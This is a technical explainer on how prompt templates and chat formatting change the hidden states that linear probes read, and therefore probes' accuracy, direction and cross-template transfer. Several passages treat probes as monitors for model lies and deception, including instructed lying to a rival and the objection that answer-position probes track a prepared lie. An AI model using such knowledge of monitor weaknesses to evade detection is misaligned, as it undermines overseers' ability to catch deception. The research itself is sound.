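# Prompt templates and chat formatting in probing experiments

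## What a probe reads and what a template adds

Probing is a method for studying what a neural network represents internally. A researcher runs labelled inputs through a trained model, records the numbers the model computes on the way to its output, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from those numbers. Researchers have built probes to detect false statements, deceptive answers and harmful requests. A probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*), which makes it attractive as a safety monitor.

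In probing experiments, the model rarely receives the item, the text whose property the probe should predict, on its own. The item usually appears inside a template, which is fixed surrounding text such as a question, an instruction, chat markup or a series of worked examples. Because a language model computes its activations from all the text it has received so far, a template can change the activations the probe reads even when the item stays the same.

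### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that many probing papers use, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. If its tokenizer splits "The city of Paris is in France." into eight tokens, the layers produce 256 hidden states, and the experimenter has to choose among them.

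The Paris sentence comes from a widely used set of true and false statements about cities, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, assembled. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on 1,116 of these statements and kept 478 for testing. They took the hidden state of the final token at one layer and fitted a logistic regression:

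p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the hidden state, μ is the mean hidden state of the training items, w is a vector of weights, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Subtracting a mean is called centring, and the choice of mean matters a good deal when there are several templates. Training adjusts w until true statements get high probabilities and false statements get low ones, and the resulting w is the probe direction. Only the component of h along w affects the score, so changing h by any amount at right angles to w leaves the probe's output the same.

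A simpler method skips the optimization and uses the difference between the mean hidden state of the true items and that of the false items as the direction. Marks and Tegmark argue that this difference of class means can be the better guess at how a model represents truth. If a second feature varies independently of truth and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression will tilt w away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. That helps classification on similar data but gives a different direction from the one the researcher wanted. Because the two methods can give different directions from identical hidden states, a comparison of directions across templates has to use the same method throughout.

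### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of test items that the probe puts on the right side of a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. Because AUROC uses no threshold, it stays the same when a template shifts every score equally, but accuracy can change. Suppose every true statement scores +1 and every false one −1, with the threshold at 0. If a new template adds 3 to every score, all items land on the "true" side and accuracy drops to 50% on a balanced set, while AUROC stays at 1.0.

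An AUROC far below 0.5 means the probe ranks items in reverse. Poulis and colleagues saw this when they trained probes in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B on affirmative city statements and tested them on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia."). AUROC was close to 0, so the hidden states separated the two classes, but with the sign flipped.

When the two classes are equally large and their scores follow bell curves, AUROC has a closed form, which Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use in their analysis of transfer:

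AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and s is the distance between the two classes' mean scores divided by the typical spread within a class. A template can lower AUROC by shrinking the distance or increasing the spread, but shifting every score by the same amount does not change AUROC.

### Text before the item and text after it

The language models in these experiments use causal attention, so the computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones. Ok and Lee (2026) measured the effect of this restriction in *Lost in the Prompt Order* by giving 21 such models multiple-choice questions about a passage, with the passage placed either before or after the question and options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, which is about the same as with no passage. In encoder-only models such as BERT, where attention runs in both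 directions, the gap was 0.02 points.

Their explanation is that, under causal attention, the hidden states of option tokens that come before the passage contain nothing about it. The last token of the prompt can still draw on the passage, but it has to use those states to compare the passage and options in a single step. When Ok and Lee copied the option states from the passage-first run into the passage-last run, accuracy rose by 6.0 points. The increase supports their explanation, but it is less than half of the gap, so the option states probably account for only part of it.

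Template text placed before the item can change the hidden states of all the item's tokens, while text placed after it changes none of them, as long as the tokenizer still splits the item the same way. Text placed after the item also adds new tokens, whose hidden states depend on the item and which the experimenter can probe.

### One statement in six forms

The table shows the Paris statement without a template and in five templates, with the last token of each. Poulis and colleagues used the same question, and the few-shot form follows Marks and Tegmark's pattern with other cities. Words in parentheses stand for special tokens in the Llama 3 chat format.

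| Form | What the model receives | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | The city of Paris is in France. | the period |
| Question | Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer: | the colon |
| Instruction | Read the following sentence. The city of Paris is in France. | the period |
| Chat markup | (start of text, user header) The city of Paris is in France. (end of turn, assistant header) | the end of the assistant header |
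| System prompt | (start of text, system header) You check facts. (end of turn, user header) The city of Paris is in France. (end of turn, assistant header) | the end of the assistant header |
| Few-shot | The city of Lima is in Peru. This statement is: TRUE. The city of Oslo is in Chile. This statement is: FALSE. The city of Paris is in France. This statement is: | the colon |

The headers mark whose turn it is. Hugging Face's library documentation, *Chat templates*, explains that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens just as a base model does, so the headers are tokens like any others to the model. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a Llama 3 prompt always ends with the assistant header. A researcher who moves from bare statements to chat markup and still reads the last token therefore changes both the context around the item and the token that the probe reads. Moving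 from the bare form to the instruction, or adding the system prompt to the chat markup, changes only the context.

The reading position matters because the model computes different things at different tokens. Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2-13B on a few-shot prompt that ended in a false statement (Chicago is in Canada) and on a copy that ended in a true one (Toronto is in Canada). They copied hidden states one at a time from the true run into the false run and recorded how far the model's preference shifted towards "TRUE". Hidden states in three places had a large effect: over the city name, over the statement's last word and period, and at the end of the prompt. The states at the end of the prompt already decoded directly to "true" or "TRUE", so a probe on the final colon reads something very close to the answer that the model is about to give. The states over the period come before the final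 request for a verdict, and Marks and Tegmark take them to represent the truth of the statement itself. Moving the reading position by even one token can change the result. When they used the last word instead of the period, the main variation in the hidden states was sometimes just which word it was, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

The identity of the last token does not always matter. Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon in their question template with a period and got nearly the same probe directions in the layers where truth becomes readable. Choosing a token by counting back from the end is riskier. Jayabahu (2026) notes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that the assistant header takes up more tokens in Llama than in Gemma models, so "third from last" picks out different kinds of token in the two families. Some experimenters average over several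 tokens instead. Tsatsos, for example, uses the last eight tokens of the prompt, but under a template those eight may include little of the item.

### Three measures of template sensitivity

When a paper reports that a probe is sensitive to the template, the number behind the claim may be any of three.

The simplest measure is accuracy or AUROC from training and testing a probe under one template, repeated for each template. High scores under every template show that a linear probe can recover the label under each one. They do not show whether the probes have anything in common, because each template has its own fitted w. A low score under one template shows that this kind of probe recovers less at the chosen layer and token, but not that the model has lost the information.

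Cross-template transfer means training a probe under template A and testing it, unchanged, under template B. This is the test that matters to anyone who wants to deploy a probe on prompts that look different from the training data. A failure is hard to interpret, though. The signal may be absent under B or lie along another direction, or the probe may have relied on something that correlated with the label only under A. If the metric is accuracy, a shift in the probe's outputs past the decision threshold is also enough to cause a failure.

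Cosine similarity is 1 if the two directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. Its weakness is that the calculation uses no test items.

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates. The means for true and false statements differ by 2 on the first coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, and the second coordinate is the same for all statements. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine of only 0.32, yet they rank the statements identically, so their AUROCs are equal. If the second coordinate instead varies for reasons unrelated to truth, with a standard deviation of 10, probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.3) have a cosine of 0.96, but by the formula above the first has an AUROC of 0.998 and the second 0.68.

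Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, but they vary little along most directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective dimensionality under 100 for its data, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Across pairs of datasets, ordinary cosine accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.56), while a version that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it accounted for 98%. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte repeated the comparison on other models, layers and subjects. R² stayed at or above 0.93 for the weighted cosine but fell as low as 0.06 for ordinary cosine. The weighted cosine requires labelled data from the target setting, and its R² drops to 0.79 when the reference direction is a difference of class means.

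These results concern changes of dataset, while Tsatsos studied a change of model. Further training rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC of an unchanged probe changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The geometry is the same for templates, and Poulis and colleagues also found a mismatch between the angle and probe performance there. For simple factual statements, the directions from bare statements and from the question template were almost at right angles. Yet probes reached near-perfect AUROC on bare statements and still separated true from false under the question template. Transfer between the two failed sharply only in particular layers.

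A refitted probe and a transferred one can also give opposite results. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit and instructed it to report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, under system prompts of varying wording. He trained probes for the true bit on ally trials and scored them on rival trials. Probes refitted for each of 14 wordings had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe, trained under a reference wording and then frozen, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one wording, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Anyone looking only at the refitted scores would conclude that the wording had inverted the model's representation. Frozen probes can also fail. When carried over to a task in which the model had to infer the bit, they fell to 0.282, while refitted probes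 reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores, which seems right.

Two settings can share a direction even if a probe trained on one fails on the other. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that probes for ordinary factual truth scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all their datasets did well on each one. The equivalent check for templates is to train one probe on items from all of them.

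### The model's answers and the probe's reading

Researchers already know that prompts change a model's answers. Sclar and colleagues (2023) measured the effect as the gap between a model's best and worst average performance across templates. In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) instead measured how much the log-probability of a given response changes, per token, when an equivalent prompt replaces the original. For Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions, their index was 0.08 for spelling errors, 0.16 for paraphrases and 1.12 for template changes.

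None of this is direct evidence about probes. A model's processing can change even when its answer doesn't. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke models' output scores down into contributions from combinations of words. After small template edits that left the answer unchanged, most of the important contributions reversed sign or changed greatly in size. However, they calculated these contributions from outputs on partly masked inputs, not from hidden states. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes more directly. It reports that probes built for a single model were quite sensitive to a compressed prompt on the harder of the paper's prediction targets. With the same prompt and target, calibrated probes transferred from another model lost only about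 one point of AUROC.

A template change can also affect the model's output without affecting a probe's score. Changing "Answer:" to "ANSWER:" after the Paris statement may flip the model's verdict, but it cannot alter the hidden state at the statement's period, because under causal attention that state depends only on the period and the tokens before it. A probe placed there will therefore return the same score.

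## How a template changes hidden states

Suppose an experimenter runs the same items through a model under several templates and records one hidden state per run, always at the same layer and reading position. Each of these vectors splits into four parts:

h(x, t) = m + a(t) + b(x) + c(x, t)

Here m is the grand mean, the average over all items and templates. The template term a(t) is the average state under template t minus m, so it is the same for every item. The item term b(x) is the average state of item x across templates minus m, so it is the same under every template. The interaction c(x, t) is the remainder, the part of a template's effect that depends on the item inside it. Analysis of variance uses the same split. The split assumes nothing about the model, because c includes whatever the other terms leave out. Experiments are needed to measure the size and direction of c.

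Now train a probe with weights w under template A, where the mean state is m + a(A), and apply it unchanged under template B. Item x gets the score

w · (b(x) + c(x, B)) + w · (a(B) − a(A))

The last term does not contain x, so it shifts every score by the same amount. This can move scores past a fixed threshold but does not change their ranking.

A constant shift also cannot alter the direction that a researcher would find by retraining under B. Take the difference of class means. Both m and a(B) appear in the mean of the true items and in the mean of the false items, so they cancel:

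d(B) = [b̄(true) − b̄(false)] + [c̄(true, B) − c̄(false, B)]

The bars are averages over a class. The first bracket is the same for every template, so any difference between d(A) and d(B) comes from the interaction. The same is true of the logistic regression weight vector w, because centring or a free intercept absorbs the constant. But w also depends on the spread within each class, so an interaction that changes only the spread can change the direction of w without changing d.

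The interaction can also cancel the difference between the classes, or increase their spread, until no direction separates them. Retraining a linear probe will not recover the signal, but a nonlinear probe, or a probe on a different layer or token, might.

The direction of w can depend on the training questions as well as the template. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the fitted weights varied with the questions in the training set, while the difference of class means was stable for each task and layer. A researcher who finds that w changes direction between templates should therefore also fit the probe twice under one template, on different halves of the items, and measure how much the direction changes.

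### A worked example

The table uses invented hidden states with two coordinates. Under template A, the first coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, so a probe with w = (1, 0) and a threshold of 0 classifies every statement correctly. Templates B, C and D move the mean state from (0, 0) to (4, 1). C also rotates the pattern by 90 degrees, and D rearranges it. AUROC counts each tied pair of true and false statements as half correct.

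| | A (training) | B (constant shift) | C (changed direction) | D (lost signal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1) | (5, 2) | (3, 2) | (5, 2) |
| Lima is in Peru (true) | (1, −1) | (5, 0) | (5, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Oslo is in Chile (false) | (−1, 1) | (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Rome is in Japan (false) | (−1, −1) | (3, 0) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Accuracy of A's probe | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
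| Accuracy of A's probe after centring | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC of A's probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best AUROC of a refitted linear probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Without centring, A's probe labels every statement true under all three new templates, so they look equally bad. Subtracting (4, 1) from the states under B recovers the states under A exactly. Under C, the same subtraction leaves truth on the second coordinate, which A's probe does not use. A new probe with weights (0, 1) labels every statement under C correctly. If A and C are the only templates, the Paris statement has the item term (0, 1), and its interaction is (1, 0) under A and (−1, 0) under C.

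Under D, the true statements lie on one diagonal of a square and the false ones on the other. The two classes have the same mean, and every direction gives an AUROC of 0.5, so a linear probe cannot separate them. The product of the centred coordinates still distinguishes them, since it is positive for true statements and negative for false ones.

### What centring costs

Centring under template B requires the mean hidden state under B, so the researcher needs a batch of items in that template before scoring any of them. With a single input, the mean is that input's own hidden state. Subtracting it leaves the zero vector, and the probe returns a probability of 0.5 whatever the statement was. A monitor therefore cannot use centring on the first input it receives in a new prompt format. If a system always uses one known template, its developers can compute the mean in advance and reuse it.

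The batch needs no labels, but its mix of true and false statements affects the threshold. Suppose true statements score 1 on average and false ones −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. With a balanced batch, the threshold is 0 and the probe misclassifies about 2% of true statements. If 90% of the batch is true, the mean score is 0.8, so centring moves the threshold to 0.8 and the probe misclassifies about 34% of true statements. Contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a truth direction without labels, also needs a batch because it normalizes hidden states separately for each prompt template.

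### How much of the change is a constant shift

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured something close to these terms. They gave three language models and three vision-language models the same stimuli under two questions. For example, they paired 1,920 short stories with either "What topic is this text about?" or "What emotion does this text express?" They then tried to predict each last-token state under the second question from the state under the first, using increasingly flexible maps. The simplest map added a constant vector, a(B) − a(A). Later maps also allowed rotation and uniform scaling, then separate scaling of each axis, then any linear map plus a constant (an affine map). The most flexible was a small neural network.

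On held-out stimuli, the constant vector explained the largest share of the change, especially in early layers. The total change grew with depth, from between 0.0001 and 0.01 of the states' squared size in early layers to between 0.1 and 1 in the top layers.

Much of the change a new question makes to hidden states is a constant shift, which centring removes. The rest matters more than its size suggests, because adding a constant leaves all distances between items unchanged and so cannot make stories cluster by emotion when they did not before. The affine map was the first to come close to the clustering that the second question produced.

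In one intervention, they showed LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, a photograph and asked it for the capital of France. They then replaced the last token's hidden state with a mapped version meant to resemble the state for "How many people are in this image?" When the mapping only added the constant, the model stopped answering "Paris" and answered "two" for picture after picture. When it also included rotation and scaling, the model's count matched the target for five of the seven pictures they list. The constant determined the kind of answer, but the answer for a particular picture depended on rotation and scaling.

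An invertible affine map, such as a rotation, cannot make separable classes inseparable, because transforming w accordingly separates them again. But it can shrink the gap between the classes until noise hides it. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that the neural network explained little more of the change than the affine map did, which suggests that signals change direction more often than they disappear completely. However, they fitted their maps to whole hidden states, so a faint truth signal could disappear without affecting the fit much.

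Their questions also asked for different things, which is a larger change than most researchers make when rewording a template. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the maps they fitted to three paraphrases of the emotion question predicted the hidden states under the original wording about as well as maps fitted to that wording, except in the earliest layers.

### A direction that follows phrasing

A constant shift affects a probe only through its component along w, so its size alone does not determine whether it matters. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) compared the shift's direction with w in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model would obey an instruction such as "do not include these keywords". Using the hidden state just before the response began, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 across four chat models on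 tasks outside the training set, but averaged only 0.50 to 0.56 on instruction types outside it.

To find out what the direction represented, Heo and colleagues edited each of 20 prompts with forbidden keywords in three ways. They rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning, made the instruction easier, or replaced the task with one more familiar to the model. For each kind of edit, they made five versions of the prompt, averaged their hidden states, and subtracted the original prompt's hidden state to get a vector. In both models they tested, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat, the vector from rephrasing had a higher cosine similarity with the probe direction than the vectors from the other two edits. They conclude that the direction is more closely related to phrasing than to difficulty.

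If that is right, rewording a prompt changes the probe's score even when the task and the instruction stay the same. Whether this is an error depends on what the probe is meant to measure. A truth probe's score should stay the same when "The city of Paris is in France" is reworded, because the statement is still true. But rewording an instruction may well change whether the model obeys it, and then a compliance probe's score should change too. Heo and colleagues did not check in this analysis whether compliance changed along with the score. Cosine also ignores length, so the result shows the direction in which rephrasing moves the state but not how far. The evidence is limited to 20 prompts of one instruction type, reworded by GPT-4.

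The probe could fail on new instruction types because the direction changed. Another possible explanation is that a probe trained on several types gets part of its score by detecting the type, since models follow some types more often than others (Phi-3 always got keyword frequency right).

### Why similar states can give different readings

Some researchers measure template sensitivity by comparing hidden states directly. In *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They interrupted Qwen3-8B partway through its reasoning, appended a phrase that calls for an answer, and averaged the hidden states over the answer it generated. They call this answer probing, although it involves no trained classifier. For 100 interrupted trajectories, they compared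 three phrases: a plain "Final answer:", one that refers back to the reasoning, and one that presents the answer as the model's best at that point. The average cosine similarity between the resulting states was 0.9516, which they interpret as high consistency in the representation.

That number is hard to interpret on its own. The average covers the answer's tokens and not the phrase's, so whenever the model writes the same answer after two phrases, the averaged states come from identical tokens. A more general problem is that hidden states can share a large component that has nothing to do with the item. Suppose each state consists of a common component of length K and an item-specific part of length s at right angles to it. Let ρ be the cosine between an item's specific parts under two templates. The cosine between the full states is then

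(K² + ρs²) / (K² + s²)

With K = 10 and s = 1, the cosine is 0.990 when ρ = 0 and 0.980 when ρ = −1. When ρ = 0, the item-specific parts under the two templates are at right angles, so a probe trained under one template may detect nothing under the other. When ρ = −1, the item-specific parts all reverse direction, and the probe ranks the items in reverse order. A cosine of 0.9516 is compatible with ρ = 0 if the common component is about 4.4 times as long as the item-specific part.

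The missing baseline is the cosine between different trajectories under the same phrase. If that were also about 0.95, changing the phrase would alter the state as much as changing the trajectory. Elsewhere in the paper, Fang and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.95 between text embeddings of full responses to one puzzle, and they suggest this similarity is why the embeddings separated different solutions poorly. Those embeddings came from another model, so the two interpretations don't contradict each other, but they show that the same cosine can mean different things for different models. Subtracting each template's mean before taking the cosine would remove the common component. Cosines between probe directions largely avoid this problem, since a component common to both classes cancels when the probe compares them.

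Their better evidence is that changing the phrase had little effect on the results of the search method they built on these states. The share of correct answers stayed between 94.4% and 94.6%, and the share of distinct solution types found stayed between 69.1% and 69.5%. But the method only compares states produced under the same phrase, so it never applies a direction from one phrase to states produced under another.

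### Whether the signal survives

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, trained probes and also found a small effect. For each dataset, they compared ten minimal prompts, which present the text without explaining the task, with ten that state the task and list the possible labels. On sentiment classification, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B chose the right label 69.2% of the time with minimal prompts and 85.4% with instructions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 14.4 points to 0.6.

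Pecher and colleagues trained a regularized linear probe at every layer for each prompt. In the middle layers, the probes did well with both underspecified prompts and instructions, with slightly higher accuracy for instructions. They conclude that underspecified prompts have only a marginal impact on internal representations and that the problems arise in the last layers. MMLU was an exception, as instructions gave clearly better probes for Llama-3.1 and probes on Llama-2 stayed around chance.

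They appear to have trained and tested each probe under the same prompt, so the result is good evidence that the signal is not lost in the middle layers, at least for sentiment and news topics, which a model can often identify from individual words. The result is not evidence about the other two effects, because each prompt had its own w and threshold. The averages over ten prompts could also hide one prompt that did badly.

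Probe accuracy peaked around layer 20 and fell to roughly chance by the last layer, which is odd because the model chooses its own label by applying a normalization and a linear map to its final hidden state. If the probes read that same state, a well-fitted probe should do about as well as the model, which was far above chance on sentiment. The drop may therefore come more from how the probes were scaled or regularized than from missing information.

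Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found much larger losses, but they altered the statements, not the templates around them. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, put them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the text was by its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. They trained and tested each probe on statements altered in the same way, so neither a shifted threshold nor a changed direction can explain the losses.

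For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple true and false statements, linear and nonlinear probes both had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the original wording, but their AUROCs fell as perplexity rose. The pattern held across ten models from four families, though its strength varied widely. The standardized slope of AUROC against perplexity was −0.07 for Gemma-3-4B and −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B. These slopes are more useful for comparing results within one analysis than for judging how large the effect is, since Haller and colleagues report −1.76 for one probe on MMLU in one analysis and −0.53 for the same probe in another. AUROC fell about as steeply on questions the model answered correctly as on the full set.

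Perplexity does not fully explain the drops in probe performance, since translation lowered AUROC without measurably raising perplexity. Negation neither raised perplexity measurably nor lowered the nonlinear probe's AUROC. By contrast, when Poulis and colleagues tested probes trained on affirmative statements about cities, the probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. If retraining the probe restores the score, negation has changed how the model encodes truth without erasing it. Haller and colleagues similarly attribute earlier failures on negated statements to the trained probe rather than the representation.

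Some of the losses may have simpler causes than brittle knowledge. A typo in a city's name can remove the word that decides whether the statement is true. The probes also read the statement's final token, and Yoda's word order usually changes which word comes last, so part of the drop could come from where the probes read. An unusual template might have a similar effect on a statement in ordinary wording, but testing that would require varying only the text around the statement.

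## Questions and instructions that make the model judge

A template can interfere with a probe, but many researchers add one on purpose because they expect hidden states to carry a clearer judgement when the prompt asks for one. This practice, called elicitation, uses a template to make the model compute or express a property at the token that the probe reads.

A language model need not compute a property unless the prompt contains a question about it. It is trained to predict the next token, and the sentence after a statement about a city often doesn't depend on whether the statement was true. But after "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:", a good prediction of the next word does depend on truth. Under causal attention, the hidden state at the final colon can hold the result, because the colon comes after both the question and the statement. If these three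 premises are right, a probe on that colon should detect truth more accurately than a probe on the period of the bare statement.

The argument shows only that a question could help. A question cannot give a model an ability it lacks. A model may also compute truth without a question, since truth is useful for predicting ordinary text. A document with one false sentence, for example, is more likely to contain another. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes on bare city statements are nearly perfect from layer 4 onward.

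### Reading templates

The practice goes back to representation engineering, a method for finding directions in hidden states that correspond to concepts such as honesty or happiness and using them to monitor or steer a model. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) placed each text inside a reading template. For truthfulness, the template opens with "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", gives a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". They recorded the hidden state of the last token, where the model is about to predict how truthful the answer is. To find a direction, they took 5 to 128 pairs of texts, subtracted one hidden state from the other in each pair, and computed the first principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering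 for Large-Language Models*, presents the method as foundational.

Their reasons for using the template are similar to the premises above. They report that texts rich in a concept do not reliably produce a distinct response by themselves, but that the template produces one even with unlabelled texts. For encoder models, whose attention runs in both directions, they left out the words after the text, presumably because the representation of a concept word placed before the text can already include information from the text.

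They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The answer to which LLaMA-2-Chat gave the highest probability was right 32.3% of the time, averaged over three model sizes. Asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words raised this by about 15 points, to 47.2%, without any probe. Directions from hidden states reached 56.8% to 60.7%. The comparison doesn't include reading hidden states without the template, so it's unclear how much of this further gain comes from the template.

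### Nine tasks with and without a question

Poulis and colleagues compared templates with bare items. They used nine tasks, each with equal numbers of true and false items. Three tasks need only retrieval: a single fact about a city, a negated fact, and two facts joined by "and". Three involve counting, ranging from items like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." to lists of six cities with two countries to count. The other three are equations with one, two or three operations, in which a false result is off by at most 10.

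They presented the items alone and after each of several questions, with "Answer:" at the end. One question is "Is the following correct?" and another asks whether the statement is TRUE or FALSE. The rest ask whether the model can evaluate the statement or the arithmetic. They trained probes on the last token at every layer of four instruction-tuned models, two Llama and two Gemma, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

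When they trained and tested probes under the same template, adding a question did not help. The probes could detect truth under every template, but with a question they sometimes did so in later layers than with bare statements, most clearly for counting over two cities, and sometimes had a lower peak AUROC. With "Is the following correct?", the probe for three-operation equations reached only 0.59 at layer 25. Similarly, *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge in language models, mentions that in early experiments a probe did about as well on answers presented as the model's own output as on answers that the prompt asked the model to verify.

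Adding the question changed the probe direction. For all three retrieval tasks, including single facts, the direction found with the question was nearly perpendicular to the one found without it. For equations and counting, the two directions became more similar in the last layers. Differently worded questions produced closely matching directions, even though one is answered "True" or "False" and another "Yes" or "No".

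The clearest gain was in transfer between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on bare one-operation equations already separated true from false retrieval statements with a mean AUROC of 0.96, and the general questions raised this to 1.0. Probes trained on bare two-operation equations transferred only weakly, but adding a question raised their AUROC to 0.96. Equations have nothing to do with cities, so a probe that transfers between them uses something that is not specific to either subject. The question about evaluating arithmetic gave smaller gains than the general ones.

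Adding a question did not improve results on harder counting tasks. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Transfer to the counting tasks stayed low under every template. A likely explanation is that the model cannot count reliably in a single pass. If it failed only because the prompt hadn't asked it to count, a question should have helped most here. Probe performance also drops as soon as the list has three cities, when checking whether both cities match is no longer enough. However, harder items are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues cannot rule out that length contributes.

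All four models showed the limit on difficult tasks and some effect of questions on transfer. But in the Gemma models, the gain was larger for probes trained on counting than for those trained on equations. There is therefore good evidence only for Llama that a question makes arithmetic probes work on facts.

### Which words change the direction

The question template places a request for a verdict before the statement and "Answer:" after it. Poulis and colleagues varied these parts with four control templates. Two replace the question with a meaningless sentence or an instruction to read, while keeping the prompt the same length.

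| Before the statement | After it | Similarity to the bare direction | Transfer between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the following correct? | Answer: | low, almost a right angle for retrieval | better than bare for equations to facts |
| Is the following correct? | Answer. | about the same as with the colon | not reported |
| Is the following correct? | nothing | high | not reported |
| Green table running bright. | Answer: | low in most layers, but higher than with a question | like bare |
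| Read the following sentence. | Answer: | low in most layers, but higher than with a question | like bare |

Removing "Answer" returned the direction close to the bare one, so the instruction prefix alone does not produce the new direction. The result could have been different, because the question comes before the statement and causal attention would allow the statement's period to hold a verdict already. Perhaps the model computes a verdict only at a token where it has to give one, or perhaps the period holds the same assessment with or without the question. Comparing directions cannot distinguish these explanations. It would help to test whether arithmetic probes transfer better to facts when the training and test prompts both put the question before the statement and the probe reads the period.

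"Green table running bright" also rotated the direction a long way, provided the prompt ended with "Answer:". Much of the rotation occurs even when the prompt asks nothing about truth, so a near-right angle to the bare direction is weak evidence of elicitation. Improved transfer is better evidence, since the two unrelated prefixes did not produce it.

Adding "Is the following correct?" probably changes the direction little if the experimenter still reads activations at the statement's period, but adding "Answer:" and reading activations there changes it a lot. In the second case, a probe trained on bare statements may do worse, as it consistently did on counting.

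### When the falsehood comes earlier

Text after the item can also help when a probe reads the end of a conversation and the false statement came earlier. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations in which an assistant's last words are the statement. They used three formats and made a longer version of each by adding unrelated small talk at the end. They wrote all the assistant's lines in advance, so "lie" here just means a false statement. They ran the conversations through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct and always probed the last token.

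Probes trained on plain statements worked well on the short conversations and poorly on the longer ones. Training on a short conversation instead did not solve the problem. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suggest that small talk weakens the last token's attention to the falsehood. The information is still in the earlier hidden states, because added words don't change them, but whoever runs a monitor doesn't know in advance which token it should read.

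Their remedy is to end each conversation with a fixed request, which they call a key phrase, to classify the conversation for truths and lies. With this phrase at the end of both training and test conversations, transfer from short to longer conversations improved greatly in all three formats, though transfer among the short formats sometimes became slightly worse. A control phrase, a request to count the letters in the conversation, helped less but was still better than no phrase.

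The control separates the benefit of a fixed ending, which gives training and test prompts the same last tokens, from the further benefit of asking about lies. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the hidden states for every format and topic, so the gain from the letter-counting phrase must come from the interaction and not from a constant shift.

The same centring makes the probes hard to use on single conversations. Both models have about 8 billion parameters and the falsehoods are simple, so the key phrase may work less well, or be less necessary, for models of other sizes or for more complex falsehoods.

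### The prepared-answer objection

A probe on the colon of "Answer:" reads the hidden state from which the model predicts its next word. It may therefore detect the word that the model is about to produce, and not an assessment that exists apart from that word. In the final layer, the connection follows from how the model computes its output:

log [p(Yes) / p(No)] = (u(Yes) − u(No)) · norm(h)

Here norm(h) is the hidden state after a final rescaling, and u is the vector of output weights for each word. A linear probe with the right weights can reproduce the model's own choice, in which case it gives no more information than reading the answer. This is a serious problem for lie detection, because a model about to lie is preparing a false answer.

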